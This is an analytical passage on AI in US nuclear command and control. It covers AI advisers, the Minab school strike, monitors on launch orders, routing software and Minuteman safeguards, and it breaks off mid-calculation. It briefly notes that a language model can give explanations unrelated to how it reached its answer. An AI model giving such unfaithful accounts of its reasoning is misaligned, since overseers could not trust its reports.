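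Those participants were members of the public who were not facing a real attack, so the result is only weak evidence about how presidents and generals would behave. Still, it raises the concern that a short course on AI could move senior officials from distrust to excessive trust. Rehearsals in which the AI adviser is sometimes wrong might prepare them better. The military could also use these rehearsals to measure how often officials notice the errors. For an AI in this role, that measurement matters more than another test of the model alone.

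Scharre also worries about distrust. A president who does not know whether to believe the algorithm has another source of uncertainty, and may spend the time it saved discussing the software. Asking the model to explain itself would not necessarily help because, as Scharre pointed out, a language model can give a reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

### The school in Minab

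On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime. As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

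The error behind the Minab school strike seems to have begun with an outdated record. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but military intelligence had not adequately updated its file, and the mistake then passed through the targeting process. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) also analysed the strike in March as an intelligence failure. Others suspected automation from the start. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

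AI probably contributed to the strike on the Iranian school, but how much remains unclear. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for intelligence and targeting, had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the officials told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. The headline blames AI alone, which goes further than the officials did. The Pentagon has not published the review. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

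If Petraeus is right, a human was in the loop for the Minab strike and the school was still hit. Someone approving a strike at the end of such a process cannot tell from a line on a target list that the file behind it is years old. A president would be in the same position, because a nuclear option is presented as a set of targets with expected results. An AI comparing several options could make every calculation correctly and still count a closed base as an active one. Nuclear planners have much more time to review their targets than planners did on the first day of the Iran war, but an outdated record can survive many reviews if every reviewer relies on the same file.

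The remedy belongs further down the hierarchy, with the people who maintain the records. They could attach the date of the last independent check to every target, and the software could block comparisons of options whose data were too old. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, instead tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). That could work well if the AI compares each record with new images from a separate source, but it will confirm the same mistakes if it relies on the same database as Maven.

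### Where the specialists disagree

Five months before the strike, Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general who once ran Project Maven, warned in a piece for the Arms Control Association that AI in ordinary intelligence systems could shape a nuclear decision without the decision-makers knowing it. He thinks language models are a more immediate danger than their distance from nuclear forces suggests, because staff may use them for a routine assessment that later feeds into a nuclear plan. At a minimum, he wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Mineiro, who argued for more AI at the CSIS debate, conceded part of his point. When asked, she said investigators could not always trace who was responsible for what AI had contributed.

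By Lin's criteria, AI is poorly suited to judging an adversary's intentions, because there is no clear right answer to learn from. He adds that decisions about nuclear weapons call for wisdom, compassion and mercy, and that people without a genuine fear of nuclear war probably shouldn't make them. These objections apply to letting a model recommend a strike, but hardly to letting it summarise a radar report.

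Scharre is the most sceptical of the group. He told the debate that, without training data from a nuclear war, a model could look reliable for years of peace and fail in the first crisis. He would reconsider if researchers could see inside a model and understand why it produced an answer, which he thought was a long way off. But in 2024 he and Michael Depp wrote that bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command offered opportunities as well as risks. Their update in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp 2026) finds that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from some work such as cybersecurity for NC3. The department has concentrated its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis and other operations, and used AI for the first two in the Iran war. Scharre and Depp also see modest progress among nuclear-armed states on human control, with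 much left to do. If they are right about the Pentagon's priorities, AI is more likely to reach the president through the ordinary intelligence systems that worry Shanahan than through a purpose-built nuclear adviser.

Those who want more AI support disagree about its role in developing and comparing response options. Mineiro accepts almost any use of AI short of an automated launch, but said in the debate that she did not expect it to generate the nuclear response and that it could not replace rigorous planning. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist who appeared with Vaddi on ChinaTalk, calls a ban on AI throughout NC3 "profoundly wrong" but would reserve the initial decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Peters wants AI to compare possible strikes, and argues that if models predict an adversary better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

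Much depends on whether AI models can predict how an adversary will react, and the military could test part of this. It could ask models and experts to forecast how China or Russia will react to sanctions, exercises and limited conventional strikes, then compare the forecasts with what happens. Good results would justify using the models in planning, where staff have weeks to question a forecast and look for the assumption that drives it. They would be a poor reason to have the models rank strike options during the emergency conference, because they would not show that the models could predict a leader who believed a nuclear attack was coming.

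In the minutes after a missile warning, an AI adviser is best used to provide information that people can check. It could show any disagreement between the sensors and when the next radar should be able to see the missiles. A president who knows that better evidence will arrive in three minutes has a concrete reason to wait for it.

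## Checks on an order while it is being sent

The command centre is the last place where one check can cover every missile crew, submarine and bomber. Once it has sent the president's order, monitors would have to catch the same mistake in many places at once.

### What the codes prove

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) says that the emergency conference becomes a "nuclear decision conference" when the president wants to discuss strike options. The deputy director of operations, who is in charge of the National Military Command Center, runs it. Hays adds that these conferences follow a script and that staff record the decisions. To give an order, the president uses a code on a card known as the "biscuit". This code, often called a launch code, unlocks nothing and only confirms to the command centre that the speaker is the president.

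Staff then write the emergency action message, which is about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Staff could send it within a minute of hearing the order. They send it over several channels at once, including ordinary military radio, satellite links and very-low-frequency signals that penetrate seawater, so submarines can receive it without surfacing. Crews who receive the message compare its authentication codes with codes on sealed cards they already hold.

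The first check shows that the president gave the order, and the second shows that the message came from a genuine command centre. A message can pass both and still be wrong. Staff might encode a different strike plan from the one the president chose or send a practice order as a live one, or the order might rest on a false alarm. The codes would match in all three cases, and the crews would have what Knight-Boyle calls "effectively no context" for judging the order.

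A monitor in the command centre could catch the wrong plan and the practice order by comparing the message with a record of what the president decided. It could not catch the false alarm this way, because the message and the record would match.

### What a monitor could compare

Four kinds of record would be useful, but each can look suspicious when the order is valid:

| Record | What would suggest a mistake | Why a valid order might look the same |
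|---|---|---|
| Decision conference | No conference took place, or the president chose another plan | Damage has cut the monitor off from the record |
| Alert level | The forces are at peacetime readiness | A surprise attack left no time to raise it |
| Exercise schedule | The message matches a practice order due that hour | A real attack began during the exercise |
| Other channels | The copies differ, or only one channel carries the message | Jamming or damage has affected the other channels |

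The conference record is the strongest evidence, because it shows most directly whether the president gave the order. The alert level is weaker evidence. US forces use a scale called DEFCON, which runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 when nuclear war is imminent or under way. An order sent at level 5 would be strange in a slow crisis, when the Joint Chiefs would have had days to raise the alert level, but not in a surprise attack.

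The monitor should compare the message with the plan the president chose, not with the list of prepared options, because the president does not have to choose from that list. Strategic Command can build a small new strike plan during a crisis, with a quick legal review, and a monitor that recognised only the prepared plans would flag a valid order for the new one as an error.

These checks don't need machine learning, because fixed rules can compare a plan number or check whether a conference took place. Engineers can test every combination of answers in advance, which suits nuclear planners, who have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, according to Mishra and Reiner. A machine learning model would also have only practice orders to learn from, because no president has ever sent a launch order through this system.

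Two officers could separately enter the plan they heard the president choose on the conference, and ordinary software could compare the two entries with the message. This would be simpler than having AI listen to the conference and identify the plan, and it would avoid making a speech-recognition error a reason to hold a valid order.

### A practice order in the live system

Suppose a command centre's practice launch order enters the live system by mistake, much as simulated data entered the warning system in 1979. If the order carried only practice codes, the crews would find that the codes did not match their cards, and the existing safeguards would stop it. The order would be dangerous if it somehow carried valid codes.

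The monitor finds that the codes are valid, but also that no decision conference has taken place, no sensor is reporting missiles, the forces are at peacetime readiness, and the exercise schedule lists the same plan for that hour. It holds the message and alerts the deputy director of operations at the Pentagon, who should know whether the president has called. It also alerts the senior officer on duty at Strategic Command's Global Operations Center in Nebraska, in case the deputy director's own staff made the mistake and are slow to recognise it.

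Both officers see the same question on their screens, "Did the president give this order?", above the records that caused the hold. They can establish the answer in seconds, and they do not have to judge whether the order is a good one.

The length of the hold should depend on whether an attack may be under way. With no missiles reported and no conference, the monitor could hold the message for ten minutes and then return it to the sender unless both officers had confirmed it. During a missile warning, even a 15-second hold would take up about 4 per cent of the six minutes that a submarine attack might leave the president. Either officer should be able to end that hold, and the message should go out if neither answers.

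These times are illustrative, and the difference between them matters more than the exact figures. If the officers don't respond, the monitor stops the message in the quiet case but releases it in the warning case. An error in the warning data could therefore weaken the check on orders. If the exercise had also put simulated missiles on the live displays, the monitor would treat the practice order as urgent and release it after 15 seconds unless an officer stopped it. The monitor should take its missile data directly from the sensors, not from the displays.

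The military would have very little time to correct a launch order after sending it. Land-based missiles could fire as little as two minutes after the order arrived, unless the order set a later launch time. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the whole state of an incoming missile, and the agency took 18 minutes to send a correction by email and 38 minutes by text message. The military would presumably be faster, but it would have to be about ten times as fast to correct an order within two minutes.

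### An order nobody expected

The monitor would help much less if the president telephoned the command centre on the same quiet afternoon and actually ordered a strike, because the conference record and the message would agree. The monitor could show that the forces were at peacetime readiness and no missiles were in flight, but the officers would already know that.

They would probably also act on it without prompting. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would first ask his own operations centre what was going on, then tell the president that "we need more information". He expected officers at the command centre to bring in senior advisers and to refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts would be more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

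Kehler's questions come before anyone writes a message, so a monitor that checks messages would run too late to help with them. It could still check that the right people were there to ask them. Before staff encoded an order, it could show whether Strategic Command and the lawyers were on the line and who else was missing, so that the officers could decide whether to wait.

### Seconds to act on a damaged network

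The main argument against a monitor in the command centre is that it might stop a valid order. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, described the whole system as "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision. Even a well-designed hold works against that purpose because it delays the order.

If the monitoring software treated missing data as a mismatch, it would be most likely to block an order when the country had actually been attacked. Explosions may have destroyed the fixed command centres, and their effects on the atmosphere can black out radio links. An aircraft may be sending the order with an old exercise schedule on board and no connection to the conference record. The monitor therefore has to distinguish between a record that shows no conference and a record it cannot reach. A missing conference is strong evidence of a mistake, while an unreachable record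 may only be evidence that the attack is real.

The officers' ability to override the monitor helps less than it appears to. If the monitor wrongly holds valid orders mainly because the network is damaged, the officers will also be hard to reach. Suppose it wrongly holds one valid order in a hundred. If the officers release nine in ten of those in time, one valid order in a thousand will fail, but if they release only half, one in 200 will fail.

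An enemy would also have a strong reason to attack the monitor, because a program that can hold every launch order is a more valuable target than any single missile silo. AI can help defend a network, but, as in the warning chain, it also gives attackers a new way in. Hruby and Miller argue that good cybersecurity makes nuclear war less likely because an adversary who doubts that hacking will work has less reason to rely on it. A monitor that looked easy to corrupt would make war more likely, since an adversary might hope to strike first and prevent the reply.

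Keeping the monitor out of the message's path would reduce both dangers. It would receive a copy of each message and could raise an alarm, but it could not stop the original. Instead, the officers' procedure would require them to wait up to 15 seconds for the monitor's result, then send the message if none had arrived. If the monitor failed, the order would go out 15 seconds late. An enemy who corrupted the monitor could still cause confusion, but could not stop the command centre from sending orders. However, hurried officers might send a mistaken message without looking at the alarm.

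The advantage of a single check is also limited, because Strategic Command's centre and the airborne command posts can send orders too. A monitor only at the Pentagon would miss their mistakes, so every centre would need its own. If all the monitors ran the same software, one fault could affect every route at once, a common-cause failure of the kind the backup centres exist to avoid.

### When software changes who decides

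Message-carrying software could affect an order even if nobody meant it to check anything. Hays warns that software that automatically reroutes messages through a network may leave out important decision-makers and create a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority. Power would pass to whoever was still connected, although no one had decided to give it to them.

An attack could damage the link to the defense secretary, and the software could then switch the conference to a faster route that leaves out the secretary's location. The other participants might take the secretary's silence for agreement, or not notice it. The president would then choose a strike after hearing only from the people the software kept on the line. There would still be a human in the loop, because the president would make the decision, but the software would have influenced whom the president heard from.

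The effect could be more serious when the order is being sent down to the crews. Knight-Boyle argues that only the senior officers at the command centre and the commander of Strategic Command know enough to recognise an unlawful order. If the software sent the message straight from the Pentagon to the crews because the link through Nebraska was slow, it would remove one of those two checks. An engineer who measured only speed would record this as an improvement, because the order would arrive sooner.

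Triage, or sorting messages by importance, raises a similar problem. A command centre may receive more reports than anyone can read, so software could put the most urgent first. If the software had learned that reports of missiles are urgent and reports of equipment trouble are routine, it might put a radar site's warning that its data were faulty at the bottom of the list. Decision-makers would still have access to the warning but might never see it.

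Officials have tried to shift authority in this part of the chain. In 1974 defense secretary James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to check any nuclear order with him or the secretary of state. In the last days of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him if Trump gave such an order. Both steps were legally doubtful, because the officers did not have to comply. But Congress could question Milley about his request, and did. If a routing program had cut out the same people, there might have been nobody to question and no record of anything unusual.

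Hays rates these dangers as medium, below the danger of an AI that launches weapons without human approval. That rating seems right for a conference that loses one of its several advisers, but too low for software that bypasses Strategic Command, because the crews further down cannot replace the lost check.

The best protection is to let the software choose the route but not the recipients. People would decide in advance who must be on the conference and which centres must see an order, and the software would look for ways to reach them. If it failed to reach someone, it would display the failure on every screen, and a person would decide whether to go ahead. Sending an order could not depend on reaching everyone on the list, because an enemy could then stop it by killing one official.

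Inspectors could miss this problem if they tested the routing software only as communications equipment. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for independent reviews of how AI could contribute to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. It argued that AI acts across nuclear systems rather than as a separate piece of hardware. To test routing software, reviewers could cut links during an exercise and record how quickly the message arrived and who dropped out of the conference.

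### AI that only keeps the channels open

With those limits, routing may be the best use of AI in this part of the order chain. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command argued for this use at a 2025 panel covered by The War Zone. In a future network, he said, signals will go "in 100 different directions", some of them through compromised links, and a human operator will not be able to tell which path is fastest and safest. Software could monitor the whole network and find a new path when one failed.

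This kind of AI does not judge an order, so it cannot mistake a valid one for an error. Engineers can also test it far more thoroughly than a program that looks for mistaken launch orders, because links fail every day and engineers can check whether each message arrived intact. Hruby and Miller suggest learning from less dangerous military networks first, and consider this use relatively low in risk and probably stabilising. Nuclear and conventional forces share some communications, so an attack in a conventional war could damage nuclear links by accident. If the network recovered within minutes, leaders would have less reason to treat the damage as the start of a nuclear war.

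Neuman also pointed out the main weakness, which is that AI is only as good as its data, and operators may have no way of knowing if the data are corrupted. He wanted a human to make sure the data being sent are "exactly right". A person can do that for a 150-character message, but hardly for the thousands of measurements used to choose a route.

The safer design uses AI to add routes for an order, never to pick a single best one. Command centres already send each order over several channels at once, so a bad route added by the software would waste one copy without affecting the others. Sending more copies gives an enemy more chances to intercept one, but it matters more that a launch order arrives than that its route stays secret.

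Reliable channels would carry a mistaken order just as well as a valid one. A correction sent over the same channels could help if the crews received it in time and had procedures for acting on it. For land-based missiles, a correction would help only if someone noticed the mistake almost at once.

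## Monitors with launch crews and on weapons

After a command centre sends a mistaken order, only the launch crews or a mechanism on the weapons can stop it. A monitor at this level would act at the last moment before a missile leaves and would come after every possible error, including a launch without an order, which does not pass through any other check.

A monitor in a single silo might also do less harm when it makes a mistake. If it wrongly held a valid order, it would stop one missile, whereas the same error by a monitor in the command centre could stop the whole force.

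But the monitor would lack context, just as the crews do. It could easily recognise a launch without an order, but it could hardly tell when a valid order rested on a false alarm. Existing safeguards are also good at stopping unauthorised launches but poor at catching valid orders based on false alarms.

### Two officers, two votes and an inhibit command

Two officers run each Minuteman launch centre, an underground room connected by cable to the missile silos. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016) describes how the two-person rule works there. The launch keys and authentication documents are in a safe with two combination locks, so neither officer can open it alone. At each change of shift, the new crew uses a special viewer to check the seals on the launch controls for tampering. The launch switches are 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to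 Doomsday*, so one person cannot turn both at once.

Two officers who conspired could still send only one launch vote, and the second would have to come from another crew or an airborne command post. The crews also have to "enable" the missile with a code from outside. In Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, an officer compares this step to cocking a pistol.

A crew can also send an inhibit command, which suspends a launch that another crew has started. This is the nearest thing Minuteman has to a monitor that can block. Crews test the command on every missile each day, using the real inhibit code to be certain it works. They test the enable command with a dummy code, so that the test cannot arm a missile. But as Wiese explains, several crews together can override a crew that tries to inhibit an authorised launch, so one crew can stop a single rogue crew but cannot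 veto the president's order.

The inhibit command works only if it reaches the missiles. In 2010, a base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 of them for almost an hour, according to an interview in The American Conservative. VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong* points out that a crew without contact could not have stopped an unauthorised launch. A former Minuteman officer made the same argument in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, but described the scenario as a remote worst case that the Pentagon considers implausible.

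### The Fletcher Committee

Some of these safeguards go back to a dispute over the first Minuteman missiles. The Air Force planned to deploy them in squadrons of 50, and two launch votes would fire the whole squadron. In 1961 defense secretary Robert McNamara pressed for changes that would let a president launch fewer missiles at a time, and by July he was also asking about safety. The Air Force set up a committee under James Fletcher of the Space General Corporation, with members from Bell Telephone Laboratories, Harvard, RAND and the CIA. The committee finished its report, published by Air Force Systems Command as *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), in September, less than a year before the first missile was due to be ready.

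Fletcher's committee found that the official safety rules dealt mainly with how people handled weapons, while Minuteman had replaced many of those people with machinery. The engineers had calculated extremely small chances of an accidental launch, but the committee thought such figures had "very little meaning" because it was much more likely that the engineers had overlooked the worst way the system could fail.

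One example was a mechanical decoder in each silo that checked the last 18 bits of the launch code. It could test a wrong code and reset itself in about a tenth of a second. The committee's engineers estimated that random electrical signals reaching the decoder would probably produce the right code within about 15 hours. The committee proposed making the decoder wait at least a minute after each wrong code, which would increase that time to about a year.

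The inhibit command had a more serious flaw. If one crew sent a launch vote and another crew inhibited it, the missiles stayed primed instead of returning to their normal state, and a single vote from a different crew would launch them. Some crews might not know that the missiles were primed, and only a visit to each silo could reset them. The committee wanted the missiles to reset automatically after a short delay.

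The committee also considered a much stronger check, stationing at least one officer in a hardened room beside every silo. The officer would watch the site and keep power to the igniter and the silo door switched off unless a valid order arrived. But staffing 600 silos day and night would have doubled the missiles' operating cost over five years. Some officials also objected that engineers would become careless about other precautions if they could rely on a person at the silo, though the committee thought training could deal with that.

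It settled for a remote version of the same switch. Each launch centre would control ten switches, one per missile, and a missile could not launch until its switch was on. If a cut cable left its missile locked, one explosion at a launch centre could disable ten missiles. The designers therefore decided that a broken cable would unlock the missile, although it would still need launch votes before it could fire.

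A simpler recommendation was that the equipment in the silo erase its codes when anyone opened it, because a lone maintenance worker could otherwise read them and launch the squadron's missiles. Another was to put a wall between the two launch officers so that neither could threaten the other. By November 1961 the Air Force was working on the "Fletcher changes". Crews still have to enable a missile as a separate step.

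### Locks on the warhead

A permissive action link protects against someone who has the weapon but not the authority to use it. A thief, a rogue officer or an ally's soldiers could fire the missile or drop the bomb, but the warhead would not arm without the code.

Devices on the weapon can also stop accidents that no crew could prevent. In January 1961, a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to records published by the National Security Archive, engineers concluded that only one control switch, in its "safe" setting, prevented a catastrophe. The switch worked without any information about the outside world, as do most good safeguards at this level.

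### The disputed order on Okinawa

A crew may once have stopped a mistaken launch order that passed every code check. John Bordne was a missile mechanic on the Japanese island of Okinawa, then under US control, during the Cuban missile crisis. *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota and Rabson, 2015) published his claim that crews there received such an order on 28 October 1962. Tovish (2015), who was running a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, gave a fuller version in *The Okinawa Missiles of October*.

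Bordne says a major at the island's operations centre read out a routine broadcast of the time, the weather and a string of code. Usually the code did not match the one the crews held. This time all three parts of the code matched, and Captain William Bassett opened a pouch containing launch keys and a list of targets for his crew's four nuclear cruise missiles.

Bassett doubted the order for several reasons. US forces were at DEFCON 2, and he expected a launch order only at DEFCON 1. Three of the four targets were outside the Soviet Union. If an enemy attack had forced commanders to skip DEFCON 1, the crew should already have felt explosions. He asked the major to repeat the message, and the major read out the same valid code. Meanwhile, a lieutenant in another launch centre had begun to launch, and Bassett ordered armed airmen to shoot him if he continued without confirmation. Bassett then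 telephoned the major and told him either to raise the alert level or to cancel the order, and the major cancelled it.

Bordne's account has little support beyond his own testimony and a memoir based on his diary. Ota reported that a second veteran had confirmed the story. But the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes traced this man, who said he had been in the power room and had never heard of a launch order until Bordne told him decades later. Bruce Blair, the former launch control officer, found the sequence of events plausible but had no direct knowledge of it.

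Six other airmen who served at the Okinawa sites during the crisis told Stars and Stripes that they did not believe Bordne. One of them, Gene Stirewalt, said his team, which reviewed the crews' performance, would have been "neck-deep" in any investigation. The Air Force's historians found no record of the incident. In his rebuttal, *Near Nuclear Launch*, Mindling (2025), a missile veteran who co-wrote a history of these weapons, reports finding no evidence that air forces in the Pacific ever reached DEFCON 2. He also quotes a launch officer who served on Okinawa from 1965 as saying that crews had no pouches, launch keys or knowledge of the targets.

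That officer arrived three years after the crisis, and other veterans remember the equipment differently. In the emails of Perkins and Tritten (2015), the director of a missile veterans' group says nobody he asked believed Bordne, but that crews on an earlier launch system did have two pouches and two keys. In *Seconds Away From Midnight*, Mitchell (2012) interviewed Bill Horn, who served on Okinawa and rejects Bordne's story. Horn remembered a sealed canvas bag and a procedure with three separate commands.

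Mitchell's interviews also raise new problems for Bordne's account. Bordne was one of the three veterans interviewed, but the article mentions no launch order. He may have kept quiet because, by his account, the Air Force had not yet given him permission to speak. His claim that the order covered 32 missiles at four sites is harder to reconcile with the interviews, because another of the veterans, Larry Havemann, told Mitchell that his site was still unfinished during the crisis.

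Official records might settle the matter. Bordne says a court martial tried the major, and The Intercept's *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015) reported that researchers had requested the files. Scott Sagan warned that an omission from the squadron's history would not disprove the story, since "embarrassing events are sometimes covered up". Even Mindling thinks something unusual may have happened that night. But the evidence does not show that anyone sent a launch order, and several of Bordne's details look wrong.

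If the story is true, the codes worked perfectly but gave no protection against a mistaken order. The crew stopped the launch by using information from outside the message. The major repeated his mistake when asked for the message again, but a direct question made him notice it. A monitor that flags an order as doubtful should therefore send a question to a person, and should keep the flag even if a second valid copy of the order arrives.

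The story would also show that the crews' judgement was uneven, since one officer doubted the order and another was ready to carry it out. Bassett's main reason for doubting it may have been mistaken. Mindling says these missiles were ready to launch at every alert level. If so, a monitor that applied Bassett's rule could have blocked a valid order.

Blair described two other launch orders sent by mistake. In 1967 the crew of a nuclear-armed aircraft on a carrier received a real attack order in place of an exercise order. In the early 1970s Strategic Air Command retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one. According to Blair, the ordinary code checks caught both mistakes. These cases are better evidence than Bordne's of how crews detect mistaken orders.

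### What AI could add

AI could watch the crew, look for faults in the equipment or help guard the codes.

A fixed rule can already check whether a valid message arrived before a crew turned its keys. Software with a camera might notice subtler signs of trouble, such as one officer threatening the other, but it would have almost no real cases to learn from and would produce false alarms. The United States has 45 Minuteman launch centres, so one crew shift a day in each makes about 16,000 shifts a year. A monitor that wrongly flagged one shift in a thousand would raise about 16 false alarms a year. There is no publicly known case of a Minuteman crew trying to launch without an order. Such a monitor might help by alerting an investigator, but it should not be able to block a launch.

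Catching minor breaches of procedure is a more realistic goal for monitors. The interview in The American Conservative mentions that the Air Force took 17 launch officers off duty in one year for safety violations. Software that compared logs with the required steps might find such lapses sooner, and it could run after the shift, well away from the launch controls.

AI is better suited to finding equipment faults. A Minuteman silo normally reports its condition about every 40 seconds, or nearly 800,000 times a year, and crews test the launch, enable and inhibit circuits daily. Engineers could train a model on this record of normal operation to look for components that are starting to fail. If the model had given warning of the 2010 outage, it would have protected the crews' ability to send the inhibit command as well as the missiles' readiness. The model could work from a copy of the data,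 so it would need no connection that could send commands to the silo.

AI is less useful for guarding arming codes. A seal, a lock that limits guesses and a circuit that erases the code are easier to test than a model. A model that could read the codes would also be another place a thief could steal them from.

Any of these uses could remove some of the steps that are deliberately slow and awkward to make people pay attention. Minuteman crews once read displays and printouts to check the results of their daily tests. After a console upgrade called REACT, the computer did most of the checking and showed the crew only the exceptions. This surely saves work and catches slips that a tired officer would miss. But an officer who never reads a normal result may be slower to question an odd one. The same could happen in a launch if software checked the codes while two officers looked on.

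### Silos, submarines and bombers

Missile crews in silo fields can telephone others but have only a minute or two, and during an attack they may lose their missiles if they wait. A monitor could raise an alarm or prompt someone with a question they can answer in seconds, but it could not usefully hold the order for ten minutes.

The voting system also limits what one monitor can do. A squadron's five launch centres share its 50 missiles, and votes from two centres are enough to launch them. If a monitor led one crew to wait, the others could still launch. To prevent a launch, monitors would have to hold back at least four of the five crews, which makes it hard for one faulty monitor to stop a valid order or for one sound monitor to stop a bad one.

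The hardware would also make a monitor difficult to install and maintain. In most situations the Minuteman network has no connection to outside computers, and its age makes it inaccessible to most modern ones. Wiese quotes an officer who calls this "protection through antiquity". Crews may not bring unapproved electronics into the launch centre, because the devices could interfere with the equipment. A modern monitor would need testing against all of that equipment. Technicians would have to maintain identical copies at 45 launch centres or on about 400 missiles, and carry in every update by hand if the network stayed isolated. Each visit would give a disloyal technician the kind of opportunity that worried the Fletcher Committee.

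Submarines on patrol receive messages but avoid transmitting, because a signal could reveal their position. A monitor on board would therefore have only the order, earlier broadcasts and the crew's actions as evidence, and could not query the command centre. If it flagged an order as suspect, a hidden submarine could wait for a second message in many situations where a silo crew could not. The wait should end automatically, since an attack may have destroyed the sender.

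Isolation protects a submarine's software from most remote attacks, but it could also leave a fault uncorrected for weeks. Engineers would install updates in port, and several boats could leave with a bad update before anyone found it. An American crew, unlike a British one, already needs a code from outside the submarine to launch, so a monitor on an American boat would add little protection against a crew that acted on its own.

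Bombers offer the best conditions for a late check, because commanders can recall them by radio for hours. A monitor on the aircraft could compare the crew's target with the order and request confirmation several times during the flight. If jamming cut the link, the crew would have to follow a rule set in advance, and designers would have to decide whether that rule was to turn back or continue. The opportunity for a check ends when the crew releases a bomb or cruise missile.

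A bomber also has more connections than a silo or a submarine at sea. An attacker could reach the monitor through mission data, navigation signals or regular software updates. It would be safer to connect the monitor to the crew's display than to the circuit that releases the weapons.

### A weapon that can refuse

The most common objection to putting a monitor on a weapon is that it would weaken deterrence. An adversary who thinks the monitor might block a launch has less reason to fear American missiles.

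Supporters can reply that the weapons already don't work without the right codes, and that commanders already expect some missiles to fail. If each of 400 missiles had its own monitor, and each monitor wrongly blocked one valid order in a hundred at random, the United States would lose the use of about four missiles, too few to lead a sensible adversary to start a nuclear war.

But the reply depends on the refusals being independent. Four hundred copies of the same program could all misread an unusual message in the same way and block the launch of all 400 missiles. An adversary who discovered the fault could try to trigger it. This common-cause failure would remove the main advantage of placing monitors at the lowest level, which is that one mistake stops only one weapon.

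The objection also applies much more strongly to a monitor that blocks a launch unless it finds evidence of an attack than to a lock that needs a code. An adversary could hide the evidence from the monitor, whereas the lock does not depend on events that an adversary can control. Such a monitor would also prevent a president from using nuclear weapons first in a conventional war. Many people would welcome that, but US allies who rely on the threat of first use might not, and a software designer should not settle the question.

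The Fletcher Committee accepted that crews should be able to stop a launch, provided that no single officer could stop it permanently. The same rule would suit a monitor. It could withhold one crew's vote or delay one missile, and other crews could override it. That would preserve most of the deterrent, but a mistaken order could still lead to a launch if enough crews believed it.

Designers would also have to decide, as the committee did for broken cables, whether a missile can still fire when its monitor fails. If it cannot, an enemy can disable the missile by damaging the monitor, but if it can, a saboteur can remove the safeguard the same way. The committee put survival first for silos, and a military that expected to come under attack would probably make the same choice.

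### Destroying a missile after launch

Long-range missiles on test flights carry a system that lets a safety officer destroy them by radio if they go off course. US nuclear missiles on alert do not carry one. If they did, commanders could in principle destroy, in flight, a missile that should not have been launched.

A Minuteman's main rocket stages burn for only about three minutes, and destroying them after they burn out and separate would not stop the warhead. For commanders to be able to act during most of a half-hour flight, the receiver would have to travel with the warhead and permanently disable its arming system. A correction that took 18 minutes, like the one after Hawaii's false missile alert, would then be soon enough to disarm an intercontinental missile but too late for a submarine missile with a 15-minute flight.

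This check has an advantage over all the others when the error is a false alarm, because it can use evidence that isn't available before launch. Suppose satellites report an attack that should land in 30 minutes, and the president launches at minute 25. If nothing has exploded five minutes later, that is the best possible evidence that the alarm was false, and the American missiles still have about 25 minutes to fly.

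An enemy that obtained the disarming codes could stop a genuine retaliation in flight. A separate code for each missile would limit the damage from one theft, but staff would have to store hundreds of codes securely and find the right ones within minutes. An enemy could also jam the disarming signal, in which case the warheads would continue to their targets, as they would today.

AI could do little to help with the decision. A computer on the warhead could track its course and speed, but these would be the same whether the order was right or wrong. People on the ground would have to recognise the mistake and send the signal.

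They would also have to convince the targeted country that the missiles had been disabled. Its satellites and radars would show what looked like a real attack, and its leaders might fire back before the American warheads arrived. Those sensors might detect the rockets blowing up in the first minutes of flight. But a disarmed warhead would look the same on radar as a live one, so the country's leaders would have to take an American president's word by telephone that it was disarmed.

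## Comparing and combining the placements with numbers

Suppose that every monitor, wherever it sits, misses 10 per cent of erroneous orders and blocks 1 per cent of valid ones. Crews carry out any order their monitor lets through, and nobody overrides a block. Both rates are invented, but keeping them fixed separates the effect of the arrangement from that of software quality.

### One early monitor or eight late ones

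A single monitor in the command centre checks each order before staff send it. It passes one in ten erroneous orders, which then reach the whole force. It also blocks one in a hundred valid orders, which then reach no crew.

Suppose instead that the military gives a monitor to each of eight crews, and any crew can launch its own missiles alone. The chance that all eight monitors catch an erroneous order is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 per cent, so there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one crew launches.

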